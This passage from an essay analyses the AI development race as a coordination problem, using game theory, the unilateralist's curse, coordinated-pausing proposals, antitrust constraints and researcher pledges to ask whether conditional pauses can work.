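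Nixon also had more control over biological weapons than a president has over frontier AI. The weapons belonged to one government programme, which he could end with an order. Private companies build frontier AI in the United States, so a president who wanted to slow it would need to persuade them or find legal powers to compel them.

When the Soviet programme killed dozens of the country's own citizens at Sverdlovsk, the government lied about it and kept the programme going for more than a decade. Singer may be right that Chinese officials will reconsider when their own models do something alarming, but Sverdlovsk shows that even a deadly accident may not change a government's mind.

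## Does a refusal that depends on others work better than a lone one?

Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Many people who want AI companies to slow down instead suggest a conditional refusal, which is a commitment to stop if a stated number or set of others also stop. A company that makes this commitment doesn't fall behind if its rivals carry on, because it can carry on too, but this also means it may never stop.

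### One low stretch of wall

If ten households each maintain their own stretch of a flood wall, nine good repairs are useless when the tenth household does nothing, because the river comes in at the lowest stretch. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. AI is similar if one dangerous system is enough to harm everybody, because safety then depends on the least restrained developer. If five developers each have a 90 per cent chance of holding back, independently of one another, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent.

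The villagers may still manage well. Once nine households have repaired their stretches, the tenth has a strong reason to repair its own, because that repair now determines whether its kitchen floods. A developer whose rivals have all stopped has a similar reason to stop, but it may also be tempted to continue and have the market to itself.

Even developers that don't care about winning can fail to hold back. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who all want only the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the step's value separately, with random error. In one example, the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile. With four people,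 the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent.

When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person in effect decides for everybody, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia to hunt, as many other people could have done. A developer that sincerely believes its next model is safe may likewise be the one that has made the largest mistake in judging its safety.

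Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less ready to act alone. In their calculation, a person should act only if she puts the step's value above 0.54 when she is one of two people, or above 1 when she is one of four. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that they concede history does not clearly support this principle. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, Joseph Rotblat kept quiet in 1939 about his idea that fission could cause an explosive chain reaction, then told colleagues because he feared a German bomb. They say that this started Britain's bomb project and that it is perhaps too soon to tell whether he was wrong.

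The unilateralist's curse is a much better argument against building alone than against refusing alone, because a developer that releases a dangerous model by mistake exposes everybody to it, while rivals can continue if a developer stops by mistake. A pause that needs every developer's consent has the opposite problem, since a single sceptic can prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues retell a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but had to stay because one giantess refused.

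### Two games between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to pause or race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each developer, where *w* is the value of racing while the other pauses.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets *w* |
| A races | A gets *w*, B gets 0 | 2 each |

If *w* is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both paused.

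If *w* is 3, A prefers to pause when B pauses and to race when B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Let *p* be the chance that B pauses. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it pauses and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) if it races, so pausing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. At 60 per cent, pausing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. Two developers that both want to pause may therefore race because neither is confident enough that the other will pause.

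A conditional refusal removes the lone pauser's loss in both games. Suppose each developer can sign a promise to pause if the other signs too, and an inspector can immediately confirm that both have stopped. If both sign, each gets 4. If only one signs, its condition isn't met, so both race and get 2. A developer gets 4 or 2 by signing and only 2 by not signing, because a rival that has signed won't pause alone.

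Inspection matters more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, because each developer would like to sign and then secretly race. Suppose the pause lasts a year and the scores are monthly. If both developers pause, each gets 4 a month, or 48 in total. A cheat gets 5 a month until the other finds out and 2 a month after that, so it comes out ahead only if it can hide for more than eight months. But a lead in AI might be worth far more than a few months' scores, so a cheat might come out ahead even if it is caught sooner. In the stag hunt, neither developer wants to cheat as long as it expects the other to pause, so inspection serves mainly to reassure each that the other is pausing.

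Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more realistic version, in which two firms can change speed at any time. The danger grows as the more capable firm gets further ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last, because neither firm gains by changing its own plan. When the risk is high enough, the firms won't race forever, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

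Secrecy makes pacing harder at intermediate risk. If a rival can see a firm's capabilities only after deployment, the firm can build a larger lead before the rival reacts. Frontier developers keep their strongest models private for a time. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sustain pacing at intermediate risk if rivals see new capabilities after a short delay, but not after a long one.

### Which game is it?

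Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma, because a company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. But the lone pauser also gets 0 in the stag hunt. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer would keep racing even when certain that everyone else had stopped.

Two papers about states argue that a joint pause is better for a state than racing alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, because of its dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the second game here. The disagreement is about what the winner gets. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the market or the world will put *w* above 4, while someone who expects the winner to lose control of its own system will put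 *w* lower.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat this as a question about what governments believe. They assume that a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, then vary how bad the state thinks the catastrophe would be and how far ahead the leader is. Four situations result:

| What the states believe | What they do |
|---|---|
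| Losing the race is worse than the risk of catastrophe | Both race, especially if they are nearly level |
| The catastrophe is bad enough to prefer a joint pause | Each pauses only if it trusts the other to |
| The leader fears catastrophe enough to stop, but the laggard doesn't | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| The catastrophe would outweigh any gain from racing | Both pause, whatever the other does |

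Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, which makes a joint pause more likely. But the two sides may not come to fear it equally. Suppose A puts *w* at 3 and B puts it at 5. B will race in any case, and A knows this, so A races too. Convincing A of the danger then changes nothing unless B is also convinced or the two can make a deal with inspections.

The heads of the leading companies have described a situation closer to a stag hunt, in which each would stop if it were confident the others would too. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers are weak evidence of a stag hunt, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma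 would also want its rivals to stop and would therefore have reason to sound willing.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from the Davos remarks and models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they always stop before the danger passes a certain level. If each finds out slowly, it would rather stop only after confirming that its rival has. If each finds out very slowly, both may race until disaster. The same can happen when each firm suspects that the other will never stop.

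### What rivals should know about each other

An older model seems to support the opposite advice about secrecy. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

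Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 3 and each team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it risks less by making its own AI more dangerous. Knowing rivals' capabilities also increases the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But extra teams make disaster less likely if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and they seldom win. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger always falls when teams care less about losing to one another.

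The two results on secrecy conflict less than they first seem to, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once and can't make agreements, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching each other and can respond. A conditional refusal mainly requires each company to know whether its rivals have stopped, not how good their models are. An inspector could therefore report that a rival's training has stopped and keep the rest confidential.

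### Pausing when a model fails a test

The most detailed scheme for a joint pause is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which ties pauses to safety tests. Developers would test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, and the others would stop work on similar models when they learned of the failure. The developer would then investigate and add safeguards, probably with an outside body overseeing the work, and everyone could resume after meeting a safety threshold.

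Tying the pause to a test means nobody has to give up anything until there is evidence of danger. If such an agreement had been in place in April 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview had failed its test of hacking ability, OpenAI might have had to hold back GPT-5.5, which could carry out one of the same simulated attacks.

But Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models are similar enough to stop. They want the threshold to be high enough that pauses are rare, yet low enough to catch every dangerous model. Companies would also have reasons to manipulate the trigger. The leading company might report a false alarm to hold its rivals back, and a company that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up.

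It is also hard to check that developers have really stopped. Alaga and Schuett suggest auditors and protection for whistleblowers, and say cloud companies could cut off computing power during a pause. A developer could comply and still improve its methods on small models, then make a sudden jump when the pause ended. OpenAI has matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with offices, badges and laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators with that much access should notice a large secret training run within weeks, but they can't do that at Chinese companies that haven't let them in.

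### When competitors agree to stop

Even developers that trust one another might break the law by agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. In the *Lawfare* article *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that judges could condemn a joint pause outright. He compares the versions of the scheme that Alaga and Schuett described.

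| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | The developers | High |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor | Lower, but still serious |
| Legal requirement | A law | A regulator | Largely gone |

The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Pleading safety may not help. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by tests, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But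 a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and suits by individual states.

A public conditional refusal is hard to place in the table. When A and B each announce that they will stop if the other does, a judge might well see an offer and an acceptance, even though neither has signed anything.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by explaining which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept, and they have opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors. The cleanest solution Felstead offers is for Congress to require pauses, since a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring, but he doesn't expect this soon. Altman has said that OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an exemption before addressing safety, which is true of any step it takes alone.

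### Asking the researchers instead

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on an online forum, describes a conditional refusal that researchers could make without their employers. Each would promise to stop work on making models more capable for a set number of months if "at least N employees from each of the frontier AI labs" signed too. The suggested list has seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would publish how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, and would reveal the signatories only if every company reached N.

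The pledge deals with one of the problems of resigning alone, because a company can replace one researcher much more easily than several hundred at once. It also means that signatories don't have to stop by themselves. An employer could still dismiss people who walked out, and those on some US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse than losing a job.

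The word "each" also means that a shortfall at one company would stop the whole walkout. If the number were 100, and 500 people signed at each of six companies but only 99 at the seventh, nobody would walk out. A lower number for some companies, or a rule that any five of the seven are enough, would make the pledge easier to trigger but leave the remaining companies running.

The proposer suggests that a pledge that never takes effect would still be useful evidence that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry can't regulate itself. This is only partly right, because researchers might not sign for other reasons, such as fearing for their visas, distrusting the website or thinking the danger is small, and the published totals wouldn't distinguish between these. A pledge that got several thousand signatures and failed because of one company would be much more informative than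 one that got twelve.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition, asks much less of its signatories. In it, 1,386 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. The petition says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, but it doesn't commit anyone to stop, even if others do. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

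John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In the stag hunt this helps, because each developer needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will pause, and seeing a rival's chief scientist on the list should make it more confident. It achieves nothing by itself in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer prefers to race even if it is certain its rival will pause. Schulman also said he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

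### When the condition is never met

Small differences in wording can decide whether a conditional refusal ever takes effect. Suppose four companies will each stop once a certain number of the others have stopped.

| | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | All four stop |
| Second case | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Nobody stops |

In the first case, A stops without waiting, which is enough for B to stop, followed by C and then D. In the second case, A waits for one other company to stop, so none of them stops, although all four are sincere. They could fix this by promising to stop on the same day if enough others sign, instead of waiting until others have stopped. A and B would then satisfy each other's conditions, and C and D would follow. Parfit suggested this conditional promise, which works only if the companies say how many others they need.

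Anthropic offered in June to pause if "other developers at or near the frontier" did the same, but it didn't say how many would have to. If all of them must, any company that disagrees can block the pause, and some would. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves.

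A condition becomes an excuse when the people who set it do nothing to bring it about, or work against it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports a complaint by Alex Bores, a New York legislator, that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would require outside audits. A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, and OpenAI has since agreed to let evaluators in. But a company that says it would stop if it could check on its rivals should want audits to be compulsory for everyone.

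Governments use the same excuse. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Chinese officials could say the same about the Americans and cite President Trump's refusal to slow down. The two governments are then like the two developers who each published a program because the other would, and neither learns how the other would respond to a serious offer.

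David Sacks voiced this suspicion when he challenged the companies to slow down by themselves. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Regulatory capture means shaping the rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. His inference is too strong, because a company in a stag hunt can sincerely want a joint pause and still have good reason not to stop alone for long.

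That reason is much weaker when the pause is shorter than the developer's lead. A developer with a six-week lead could pause unconditionally for four weeks, and promise eight more if its closest rival agreed to join within those four weeks.
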